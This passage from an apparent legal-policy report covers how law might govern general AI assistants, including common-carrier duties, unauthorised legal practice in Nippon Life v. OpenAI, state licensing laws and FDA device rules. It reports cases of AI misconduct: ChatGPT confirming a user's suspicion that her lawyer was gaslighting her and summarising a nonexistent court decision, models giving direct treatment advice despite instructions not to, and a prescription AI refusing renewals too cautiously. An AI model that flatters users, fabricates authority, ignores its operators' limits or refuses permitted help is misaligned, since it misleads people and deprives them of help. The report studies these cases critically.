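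The new assistant may also respond differently to every instruction the broker has refined. Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as raw processing power and storage, must help a customer achieve comparable results after the move. For software services, the Act requires open interfaces and exportable data, which don't transfer a model's behaviour. The broker would still have to test its old prompts on the new system, which may take longer than the legal transition period.

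### A duty to serve and a duty to refuse

Common carriers have never had to accept everything, and their terms can include reasonable prohibitions. Airlines refuse explosives, and US law requires telephone companies to cut off a line when the police notify them in writing that it is being used for illegal gambling. So an assistant's obligation to refuse some requests, such as those for the sexual images covered by the EU's new bans, doesn't by itself rule out a duty to serve.

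It matters whether the duty concerns customers or requests. A duty concerning customers could bar a developer from closing a newspaper's account because of its politics, or a software company's account because it competes with the developer. Such a rule would work much as it does for telephones. It could fairly easily include exceptions for unpaid bills, fraud and legal restrictions on whom a company may supply, including any controls on remote computing.

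A duty to answer every lawful request is much less workable. An airline can define explosives in advance and scan for them, but an assistant has to judge from the conversation whether a question about lethal drug doses most likely comes from a nurse, a novelist or someone in danger. Network law depends on the operator not making such judgements. An assistant that stopped making them would lose the crisis safeguards that plaintiffs in the product cases say it should have had. A regulator that reviewed each refusal would have millions to consider every day.

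A middle course would require developers to publish their rules for refusing requests and apply them equally. A regulator could test this with pairs of requests that differ in one respect, such as requests for speeches supporting each of two political parties, or the same question sent from a rival's account and an ordinary one. Some differences would have to remain lawful. For example, a developer might give a verified pharmacist fuller answers about lethal doses than it gives an anonymous user, and a railway or telephone regulator would recognise the reason for that difference as legitimate.

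## Deciding whether it is practising a licensed profession

Professional licensing depends on what somebody does for a client and whether that person had permission to do it, whereas product and platform law depend largely on what an assistant is. A developer can give a verified pharmacist fuller answers about lethal doses because a licensing board has already checked what she knows and can end her career if she misuses it.

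Every US state reserves legal practice for lawyers it has admitted. The usual reasons, according to *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026), are to protect the public from incompetent advice and to preserve the integrity of the legal system. Medicine, pharmacy and psychotherapy have similar rules. Someone who does reserved work without a licence commits unauthorised practice, generally even if the work was good.

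### What a licence requires

ChatGPT has scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination, enough to pass in every state that uses it. A human candidate's score stays informative for years because the same person goes on to do the work, but a developer may replace the tested model within months.

A licence covers one field, usually in one state. A general assistant can move between law, medicine and therapy in a single conversation, so it would need several licences in each of the fifty US states.

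A professional licence must belong to a specific person or organisation. The federal court in Chicago admits only lawyers who are honest and of good moral character, and nobody knows how to examine a model for those qualities. The model's developer can hold some licences, as companies that run pharmacies do. But Illinois has barred corporations from providing legal services since 1917, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026).

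Duties to clients are even harder to apply to an AI assistant. A lawyer must not advise both sides of a dispute, but an assistant might help both a landlord and his tenant. Lawyers' conversations with clients are also privileged, which means that a court generally can't force either of them to reveal what was said. In February 2026 a New York federal judge, Jed Rakoff, refused to extend this privilege to a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude. According to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, he reasoned that privilege requires a trusting human relationship with a licensed professional who owes duties and faces discipline. A developer could promise confidentiality in a contract, but that would not create the privilege.

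Discipline is the last element. *ChatGPT on trial* (Curtis-Ives, 2026) lists malpractice suits, disbarment and court sanctions as ways to hold lawyers to account, and points out that no disciplinary authority can sanction ChatGPT. A court can fine the developer or order it to stop. But an order against an assistant would end the service for everyone in the state at once, whereas a disbarred lawyer's clients can find another lawyer.

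### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance from Nippon Life Insurance Company of America through her employer, Nippon Express USA. The insurer stopped paying her benefits in November 2021, and she sued. They settled in January 2024, and she gave up all claims connected with the policy in return for a payment. The court dismissed her case "with prejudice", so she could not bring it again.

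Nippon Life (2026) describes what happened next in the complaint it filed against OpenAI in Chicago on 4 March. In January 2025 Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the settlement, and he replied that she couldn't. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a ChatGPT-drafted motion to reopen the case. The motion accused her former lawyer of pressuring her to sign a blank page, but it relied on a rule about misconduct by an *opposing* party. The judge denied the motion in February 2025.

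Dela Torre filed 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices in the closed case. In a second lawsuit, to which she added Nippon Life in March 2025, she filed 44 motions and similar papers, plus 14 requests that the court accept disputed facts as established. One filing cited a 2013 federal decision that does not exist. ChatGPT supplied a summary when Nippon Life asked it about the decision.

The insurer accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, aiding an abuse of the court process and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

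The licensing claim relies on the Illinois Attorney Act, under which no "person" may practise law without a licence. The state's courts define practice to include drafting court papers and, in general, giving clients any advice on legal matters. Kalish thinks a friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have violated the Act, since the exemption for people who represent themselves doesn't extend to their friends.

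OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the suit. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that OpenAI argued ChatGPT isn't a person and has no legal knowledge or skill to apply. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own cases should decide whether her arguments were appropriate. Kalish described the suit as still pending on 9 October, and no ruling on dismissal had appeared in the news by early December.

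### Whether software can practise law

Curtis-Ives sees the word "person" as the core of the dispute. That word may be less of an obstacle than OpenAI suggests, because Nippon Life sued a company, and the 1933 decision behind the Illinois definition concerned an association of property taxpayers. The 1917 statute on corporations would fit the case even better. Kalish notes that Nippon Life didn't plead it, though the insurer could ask to amend its complaint.

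In 2007 the Ninth Circuit found that a software company had practised law through a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. The program chose where to put each customer's information and which property to claim as exempt from creditors, and it added legal citations. ChatGPT did at least as much for Dela Torre. But the ruling doesn't bind a court in Chicago, and the program, unlike ChatGPT, was sold only to prepare bankruptcy papers.

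Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency because the company also calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that advances access to justice. The two positions are easier to reconcile than he allows, since a book of legal forms improves access even though a book cannot know the law. But the comparison is limited, because a book of forms cannot read a lawyer's letter and tell the client that the lawyer is manipulating her.

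OpenAI's argument about knowledge is stronger against the other two claims, because interference with a contract requires knowledge of the contract and an intention to cause its breach. The insurer replies that OpenAI monitors conversations, and that OpenAI's report on a hacking incident described its agents as "hyperfocused" and "knowing" facts. A description of how some agents behaved in one incident is weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about the woman's settlement.

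Nippon Life is also an odd plaintiff for a licensing claim, because licensing rules mainly protect clients and courts, and the insurer was Dela Torre's opponent. If a licensed lawyer had filed the same papers, the insurer would have asked the court to sanction that lawyer. It can still ask the court to sanction Dela Torre, although she is unlikely to be able to pay $300,000.

### The argument that this is a design case

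*Designed to Cross*, by Eran Kahana, argues that the court should decide whether OpenAI built a system that would foreseeably give tailored legal conclusions without adequate controls, and that the licensing claim raises the wrong question. The paper distinguishes liability for what the system told one user from liability for what its developer allowed it to tell anyone. The first could make every conversation grounds for a lawsuit, while a ruling about design would give other developers a standard to follow.

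Kahana proposes fixed refusals that no user can override, a notice of the information the system lacks about the court and the state of the case, and outside vetting before release. The notice would be easy to add, and might have helped Dela Torre if it had included a reminder that courts rarely reopen settled cases. The refusals are much less attractive, because developers can't yet make a language model recognise every tailored legal conclusion, and a model that did so would have to refuse to help the tenant facing eviction as well as Dela Torre. As a product claim, the argument would also face the objections OpenAI has raised in the California cases.

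According to the complaint, OpenAI responded on 29 October 2025 by changing its terms to forbid tailored legal advice. Kahana places the change a year earlier, which would put it before Dela Torre's conversations. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that the policy allows such advice if a licensed professional is involved. Kahana dismisses the change as a disclaimer, and he is largely right, because a rule addressed to users doesn't stop the assistant from answering.

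### From information to advice

Anyone may publish legal information, but only a lawyer may give legal advice. Kahana argues that a system gives advice when it goes beyond general or comparative information and reaches a conclusion about a particular person's legal situation. Pierga uses a Minnesota test from 1980, under which someone becomes a lawyer's client by seeking and receiving legal advice in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it.

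Suppose the tenant facing eviction lives in Illinois and asks, "What defences can a tenant raise against eviction?" The assistant lists several, such as a faulty notice or a landlord's failure to make repairs. Every tenant could receive the same list, and a housing charity could print it as a leaflet.

The tenant then asks, "My landlord gave me five days' notice on Monday and took half the rent on Wednesday. Can he still evict me?" To answer, the assistant has to apply the law to these facts. The answer may depend on whether the notice said that only full payment would stop the landlord from ending the lease. If the assistant assumes it didn't and tells the tenant not to worry, the tenant may miss a hearing and lose the flat. A yes or no answer is advice under either test, leaving aside whether an assistant can be a lawyer.

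The tenant may ask the two questions seconds apart, and nothing on the screen marks the change. If the assistant remembers an earlier conversation about the notice, it may fit its answer to this tenant even when the question is general. A careful assistant would ask what the notice says, which makes the answer safer but also makes it look more like a lawyer's work. Similarly, in the insulin calculation, asking how many grams of carbohydrate one unit covers is the better design under product law but brings the assistant closer to practising medicine.

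Texas faced an earlier version of this problem in 1999, when a federal court found that the publisher of a program for writing wills and leases was practising law without a licence. Within months the legislature exempted software that carries a clear warning that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The exemption is easy to apply, but such a warning would probably not have stopped Dela Torre.

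### What the newer statutes regulate

Legislators have begun to write rules for AI in licensed work, and these rules control different things. A state can restrict who may claim to be a doctor or therapist. It can restrict who may do the work, whatever the provider calls itself. It can also hold the developer responsible for the outcome.

California regulates AI's use of professional titles. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since January 2026, forbids AI from implying that it holds a healthcare licence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), explains that the bill covers both developers and deployers, and applies to a system's behaviour as well as its advertising. The bill therefore prohibits an assistant from introducing itself as a nurse, but not from recommending eight units of insulin without claiming any qualification.

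The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, signed in August 2025, bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may still use AI for administrative and supplementary support, according to *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a release from the state's licensing regulator, IDFPR. The Act exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. The developer of a general assistant could try to rely on that exemption, and the company's description of its product would then matter, much as it does under the EU's AI Act.

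Nevada's law, also from 2025, combines the two approaches. It prohibits developers from representing that an AI system can provide mental healthcare, and from offering one "specifically programmed" to do work that would count as mental healthcare if a human did it. A therapy app fits that description, but a general assistant that people use for therapy probably doesn't.

Legal.io's *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* describes a broader New York bill that would bar chatbots from giving substantive advice in any licensed profession and let users sue for the resulting harm. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not be a defence. The bill cleared a Senate committee in February 2026.

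| Law or proposal | What it regulates | The tenant's second question |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 489 | Title, in healthcare only | Not covered |
| Illinois therapy Act | Act, in therapy only | Not covered, though the Attorney Act may apply |
| Nevada's 2025 law | Title and act, in mental healthcare only | Not covered |
| New York bill | Act, with damages that depend on the outcome | The assistant could not give a substantive answer |

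A rule against claiming a professional title is the easiest to obey, because a developer can test whether a model ever calls itself a doctor. It prevents deception but does nothing about wrong answers from an assistant that is honest about being software. The New York bill would cover those answers, but it would also discourage correct ones.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah, by contrast, has suspended some of its licensing rules. Under a 2024 law, the state's AI office and licensing division can sign an agreement with a company and then not enforce particular rules while it tests a service. In January 2026 Doctronic, a health technology company, began using AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* excludes new prescriptions, controlled drugs and changes to treatment. In the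 first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal.

The state's doctors learned of the programme only after it had started. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it immediately, arguing that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and drug interactions. The state refused, but later set up a working group with the board.

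Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewal in 72. The first doctor to review these agreed in about 65 cases and asked for more information in the rest. A second doctor approved most of the remaining requests, leaving about two that neither doctor would have renewed. The AI declined to renew the other 28, and reviewers thought it was too cautious in about nine of them.

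These figures are encouraging but limited. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since begun an independent review. The reviewers also judged each case on information the AI had gathered. If a patient's blood pressure had risen without symptoms, the AI and the doctor could agree on a renewal that an examination would have prevented. After about three months, the AI office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits.

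In October Utah approved three more pilots. August AI will handle refills, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes the most ambitious, in which Nolla Health's app scans a patient's face and issues a first prescription for one of eight acne creams and gels. Doctors check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards, then review a sample of at least 10% each month.

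To advance, Nolla's app must agree with the doctors in at least 95% of cases and never miss a "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not have the drug at all, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). An app that misses 3% of unsuitable patients could still meet the second condition by chance. The probability would be about 5% even if all of the first 100 patients were unsuitable, and about 74% if only ten were. That risk may be tolerable for acne cream, whose likely side effects are redness and peeling, but not for a blood thinner.

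Utah's agreements in effect apply parts of a professional licence to software. Each service is limited to a narrow field and goes through a supervised probation, and the state can withdraw its permission. Nolla's prescriptions also carry a clinician's name. Patients can still sue, because the agreements only suspend state enforcement and leave the professional standard of care unchanged. The agreements come closer to regulating outcomes than the other states' laws do, but a general assistant could hardly qualify for one, since its developer would need a separate benchmark for every kind of advice it gives.

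### Protection, access and incumbents

The case for licensing is strongest where a client can't recognise a bad answer. A person without a lawyer may never suspect that a precedent is false, whereas a lawyer who invents one risks sanctions. Pierga reports that a Missouri appeal court fined one self-represented litigant $10,000 for filing invented cases. A medical mistake may also be irreversible. In *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, Field (2026) reports that parents have sued, alleging that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce her anti-seizure drug.

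But without AI, some people would get no legal or medical help. People without lawyers brought half of all new federal appeals in 2025, according to Pierga. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of self-represented litigants' filings. Healthcare has shortages too. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), an executive at the hospital group Intermountain Health expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035. A dermatologist's visit typically costs $150 to $300, according to HealthDay, compared with about $5 a month for Nolla's app, excluding medicines.

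Dela Torre is a poor example of this need, although Kahana calls her unrepresented in practical terms. She had a lawyer who answered within days and was right, and ChatGPT replaced his advice with bad advice. The tenant who can't afford a lawyer is the better test, and the fair comparison in that case is between the assistant's answer and no answer. None of the figures above measures how often such people do better with an assistant than without one.

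Critics also argue that licensing protects existing licence holders, and the history partly supports them. Kalish recounts that in 1842 New Hampshire let any citizen over 21 practise law, and that lawyers later faced competition from corporations doing legal work. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists the California Medical Association and a labour union, SEIU California, as sponsors of the state's title law. The Illinois regulator praised the therapy ban partly for protecting professionals' jobs.

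These interests are a reason to examine how far each rule extends, but they don't show that a rule is useless. California's law places almost no burden on an honest developer, even though doctors asked for it. A ban on the act needs more justification, because it also takes away help people would have had. The justification is fairly good for reducing the dose of an epilepsy drug, where an error can kill and a doctor's supervision is part of the treatment. It is much weaker for explaining an eviction notice to a tenant who has a hearing soon and nobody else to ask.

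## Deciding whether it is a medical device

Planning how someone should come off an epilepsy drug is a doctor's work, which US states regulate by licensing doctors. Software sold for the same job may be a medical device, which the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The FDA's authority depends on the software's intended use.

### Intended use and the exemptions

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended for use in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The maker's claims are usually the main evidence of that intent. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that one marketing claim can change the analysis even when the technology stays the same.

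The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains how the FDA regulates software that is a device. The agency sorts devices by risk into Classes I, II and III. Most AI devices are in Class II and reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale (the predicate). A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use a De Novo request instead. Class III devices need full approval, based on clinical evidence. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

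In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition, and two of these exclusions matter for general assistants. The first covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. In 2024 the glucose-sensor maker Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives users personalised wellness recommendations, and the company said the feature needed no submission to the FDA, according to MedTech Dive. The second covers some clinical decision support software, which must make its recommendations to a health professional and let that professional independently review the basis for them. Software that recommends a treatment directly to a patient doesn't qualify for this exclusion.

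In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions, changes the Congressional Research Service calls somewhat deregulatory. Previously, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation was generally a device, while software that listed several options might not be. The FDA now intends not to regulate software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The wellness guidance now covers more wearables that estimate things like blood pressure, as long as their makers don't offer them for medical use. Neither revision makes much difference to an assistant that tells someone with diabetes how much insulin to take.

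### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records, and OpenAI says the product will help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI also says it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". If the maker's statement determines whether a product is a medical device, ChatGPT Health is not one.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, argues that it is a medical device anyway. The FDA may infer a maker's intention from any relevant source, including the product's design, how it is distributed and what the maker knows about how customers use it. This is a wider range of evidence than the EU's AI Act uses, since the Act relies on the provider's documents. Martin and Peile point out that OpenAI knows people bring health questions to ChatGPT. They argue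 that if OpenAI then sells a version that reads users' medical records and doesn't stop them from seeking a diagnosis, the missing safeguard is part of the design and therefore evidence of what the product is for.

OpenAI could reply that it can know about a use without intending it, just as the publisher of a medical encyclopedia can know that readers diagnose themselves with it without intending them to. Under an FDA regulation, the maker of a device that the agency has already authorised or exempted from review isn't considered to intend an unapproved use merely because it knows that doctors use the device that way. ChatGPT Health can't rely on that rule directly, but its reasoning still gives OpenAI's argument some support. Treating every missing safeguard as proof of a medical purpose would also replace a test of what the maker intends with a test of what the product can do, which is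 what BSA accuses the European Commission of doing.

The case for calling ChatGPT Health a medical device is strongest where OpenAI promises something close to diagnosis. OpenAI advertises help with test results. If a user uploads a blood test and the system explains that her low haemoglobin and small red cells suggest iron deficiency, that explanation is hard for her to distinguish from a diagnosis. The case is weaker for ordinary ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells for nearly any use.

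Martin and Peile go too far in arguing that the FDA should be obliged to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), which also concerned the FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. The legal status of ChatGPT Health may therefore stay unsettled as long as the FDA chooses not to address it.

### Device-like advice from general models

A developer might try to keep a general model outside device law by instructing it not to behave like a device. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested this approach with GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. In their prompt, they told the model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it, and that it must not give specific directives, especially in an emergency.

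They first asked the models for preventive care advice about an imaginary patient. They then asked about an emergency, which was a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they asked for help as a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, so each model gave 25 responses to each request. They then repeated the experiment with a longer prompt containing 48 examples from the FDA's guidance.

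| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| "Desperate intern" | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The percentages are the share of final responses that gave device-like advice, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment. Llama-3 also began four device-like answers about preventive care, then replaced them with an apology. Adding the examples did not change the overall rates in emergencies, but Llama-3 gave the intern device-like advice more than twice as often.

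Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That judgment is hard to reconcile with their list of recommendations, which includes Llama-3 output recommending aspirin for a severe allergic reaction and for an opioid overdose.

Both models were also 2024 versions, several generations behind current ones, and nobody seems to have published a repeat on newer models. The FDA has since revised the guidance that supplied the criteria, so it might no longer regulate some of these answers. Newer models generally follow instructions better, which could lower the percentages. That would not always be an improvement, because a model that breaks the prompt's rule by recommending adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction may save the patient.

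The legal test is intended use, so even a score of 100% would not make GPT-4 a device. The experiment shows that two general models could perform the function of a medical device even though their makers disclaimed that use, and that a written instruction did not reliably prevent this. Weissman and colleagues suggest that the FDA may need a way to authorise "generalized" decision support not tied to a particular condition, though they acknowledge that nobody knows how best to assess its safety.

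### What UpDoc left to the language model

UpDoc, a California company, took the opposite approach and sought clearance for a narrow tool, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The FDA received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the app on 23 December, classifying it as a drug dose calculator. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that in June 2026 the company announced it as the first cleared software device with patient-facing language models. Two weeks earlier, the Congressional Research Service had written that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. The mistake was understandable, because the FDA's public summary of its decision does not mention a language model.

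That summary, the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, shows how narrowly UpDoc defined its app. The app requires a prescription, and people with type 1 diabetes must not use it. A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. Patients report their readings by voice or text, and the software calculates the dose from the clinician's plan. The dosing logic is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* infers from the public documents that the language model handles the conversation and passes structured facts to the dose calculator.

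The design made it possible to compare UpDoc with an existing device, the d-Nav System, which calculates insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. Adding a conversational agent did not require the company to use the De Novo route. UpDoc submitted software documentation and a study of whether patients and clinicians could operate the app safely, but no clinical study.

The FDA also approved a change control plan, which lets a maker carry out specified changes without a new submission. UpDoc may add languages, raise the maximum dose that clinicians can set, and eventually add carbohydrate counting, as long as the dosing logic stays deterministic and the new version passes every automated test. The published list of permitted changes doesn't include replacing the language model.

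Language errors can still cause harm. If the app records a spoken "120" as "220", the calculator will produce the wrong dose, although the clinician's maximum dose limits the harm. The general assistant in the earlier insulin example has no such limit. It also guessed the ratio of insulin to carbohydrate, which a clinician would have set in a system like UpDoc's.

### The FDA's discussion paper

Few makers of generative AI want to restrict it this tightly. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026, explores how the agency might evaluate products with more open-ended inputs. It is a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public, not draft or final guidance. The FDA states that the paper proposes no change in policy, and the paper does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

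The paper also leaves open which generative AI functions are devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. The paper therefore doesn't resolve the dispute over ChatGPT Health. For products that are devices, the FDA would evaluate the finished product, including its instructions, safeguards and interface. A company that builds a triage app on a general-purpose model could not satisfy the FDA with the model's exam scores.

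### Placing three outputs on the risk grid

The FDA describes a grid for assessing risk. One axis is the activity: providing information, directing someone's action, acting under a clinician's supervision, or acting with full autonomy. The other is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, and advice on adjusting long-acting insulin ranks high, though both are only information. A system that prescribes without supervision antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

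Applied to the person who reported a glucose reading of 210 mg/dL, the grid gives roughly these results.

| Output | Activity | Consequence if wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation of how fast-acting insulin works | Information | Fairly limited, since the person still has to choose a dose | Low |
| "Take eight units" | Directing action | Severe, since two extra units could cause dangerously low blood sugar | High |
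| An agent sets the person's insulin pump to deliver eight units, and nobody approves it | Full autonomy | Severe, with less chance to catch the error | Highest |

Softer wording would do little to change how the second output is classified. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. An output can direct action without using words like "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. The FDA would also consider how a conversation develops, because a user who starts by asking how insulin works may ask about a dose three messages later.

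The order of the activities is open to question because it ranks supervised action as riskier than information that directs action. This makes sense when a doctor reads the information, but a patient at home may be unable to check an instruction such as "eight units", while a nurse who must approve a change to a pump can stop it. The FDA partly corrects for this by suggesting that patient-facing functions might move up the consequences axis.

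The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to presuming higher risk because the user is a patient. It proposes that the FDA instead consider how an output leads to clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output first. That is a better test, but it wouldn't help the maker of a home insulin adviser, because no qualified person reviews the dose.

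The Chamber also asks for objective criteria for placing a device on either axis, since two makers could describe similar products differently. Such criteria are even more important because, as Covington notes, the FDA has not explained how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III.

### Ten benchmark elements and five kinds of clinical confirmation

Software testers have traditionally run a representative sample of inputs and checked the outputs. Generative AI may have too wide a range of inputs and outputs for this to be practical, according to the FDA's paper, quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA is therefore considering a "competency-based" approach, inspired by how the medical profession assesses doctors.

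It would start with benchmarking, which means running many tests outside clinical care. Innolitics sets out the ten elements, and the maker would use those that suit the device's purpose and risk.

| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Sends people to urgent care soon enough, without sending everyone |
| Staying within scope | Resists manipulation and gradual drift, without refusing too much |
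| Handling uncertainty | Avoids false confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Follows current guidelines and knows which drugs interact |
| Gathering information | Asks follow-up questions and doesn't settle on a diagnosis too early |
| Calculation | Gets doses and unit conversions right and notices implausible values |
| Communication | Suits the user's understanding and doesn't encourage blind trust |
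| Robustness | Gives consistent answers to repeated or reworded questions |
| Performance across groups | Works for people with different accents, dialects and levels of literacy |
| Agentic skills | Plans safely, spots tool errors and stops for human approval before irreversible steps |

The maker would fix its methods and pass marks in advance. Whoever judges the answers, whether a person or a language model, should be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. The FDA is wary of public benchmarks because the questions may have been in a model's training data. It is also considering whether independent organisations could maintain test data or run parts of the assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

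Clinical confirmation would then take one of five forms. A maker could run the device on past patients' data, or in "shadow" mode, where it processes current cases but nobody treating the patients sees its output. It could also test the device with actors trained to play patients, or have clinicians judge the device's answers to real cases. The most demanding option, which the FDA would not always require, is a prospective study, in which researchers follow patients as the device is used, sometimes in a randomised trial. Where a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice".

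Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers benchmarking and confirmation essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already carry out. The more serious criticism is that makers normally derive their pass marks from a specification of what the device must do, and the FDA doesn't explain how to write one for a device with such varied outputs.

### Can an exam cover unbounded inputs?

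The FDA reasons that medical boards test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and reasoning, not every case the doctor may meet, and rely on the result for everything else. Competence testing of a device would also use a sample, so its value depends on how well a good score predicts performance on untested cases.

If a device gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 test conversations, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be almost one in 1,000, at the usual 95% level of confidence, even if the tests were a random sample of real use. With 100,000 conversations a day, that would be about 100 dangerous answers a day.

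A doctor's exam result supports a broader inference about competence than a model's does, because the doctor has also had years of supervised training and because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can manage a complicated stroke can almost certainly convert milligrams to grams. Models' abilities are much less even, as OpenAI's results on its own research tasks show. A model may also repeat a characteristic mistake with everyone who asks, whereas a doctor's mistake is limited to one practice's patients.

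The elements on uncertainty, scope and robustness are the best part of the proposal because they test what a device does at the limits of its competence. A device that reliably recognises an unfamiliar case and sends the user to a doctor doesn't need to have seen that case before. But testers can only check that behaviour on a sample of cases, too.

Competence testing therefore makes the problem of unbounded inputs easier to manage but does not solve it, and it works best when the maker has already narrowed the product's purpose. UpDoc's testers can describe its users and the insulins they will take. For an assistant that answers any health question, nobody can say with much confidence how much of the test should cover chest pain, pregnancy or a child's fever. For this reason, the Chamber is right to prefer testing specific clinical tasks over generalised "competency", although the FDA would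 already tie the tests to the device's intended use.

Some scholars would go further than the FDA. The FDA's paper cites a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel and related work by Patel and Blumenthal, both from 2026. Eglovitch reports the FDA's account of two such proposals, which hold that generative AI is too broad, adaptive and opaque for current device rules and that regulators should instead use licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic reassessment and public reporting. A licence would suit a general health assistant better than clearance for one condition at a time, but it would also treat a high score as evidence for many uses that nobody had tested. The proposal's main strength is supervised practice, which exposes the system to cases the examiners didn't think of while a clinician can still intervene.

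### Monitoring after sale and the model underneath

Testing before sale will miss some problems, so the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at that stage in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A maker could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Other AI systems might do some of the monitoring, though someone would have to evaluate them too.

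Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, has argued for this exchange since 2024 and says it is better for both industry and the FDA. The argument is good for errors that build up slowly or appear only in unusual populations, because studies before launch are unlikely to find them. It is weaker for severe harm, because monitoring detects an overdose only after someone has taken it. The exchange seems reasonable for advice about rashes but much less reasonable for advice about insulin. Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them.

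Monitoring is also harder when another company controls the model. That company can update the model without involving the device maker, which may then not know why its product behaves differently.

The FDA suggests a voluntary master file as a remedy. The developer of a general-purpose model, which the FDA calls a foundation model, would give the agency confidential information about the model's architecture, training data, known failures and performance across patient groups. The developer would also explain how it will notify customers of updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its application. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective.

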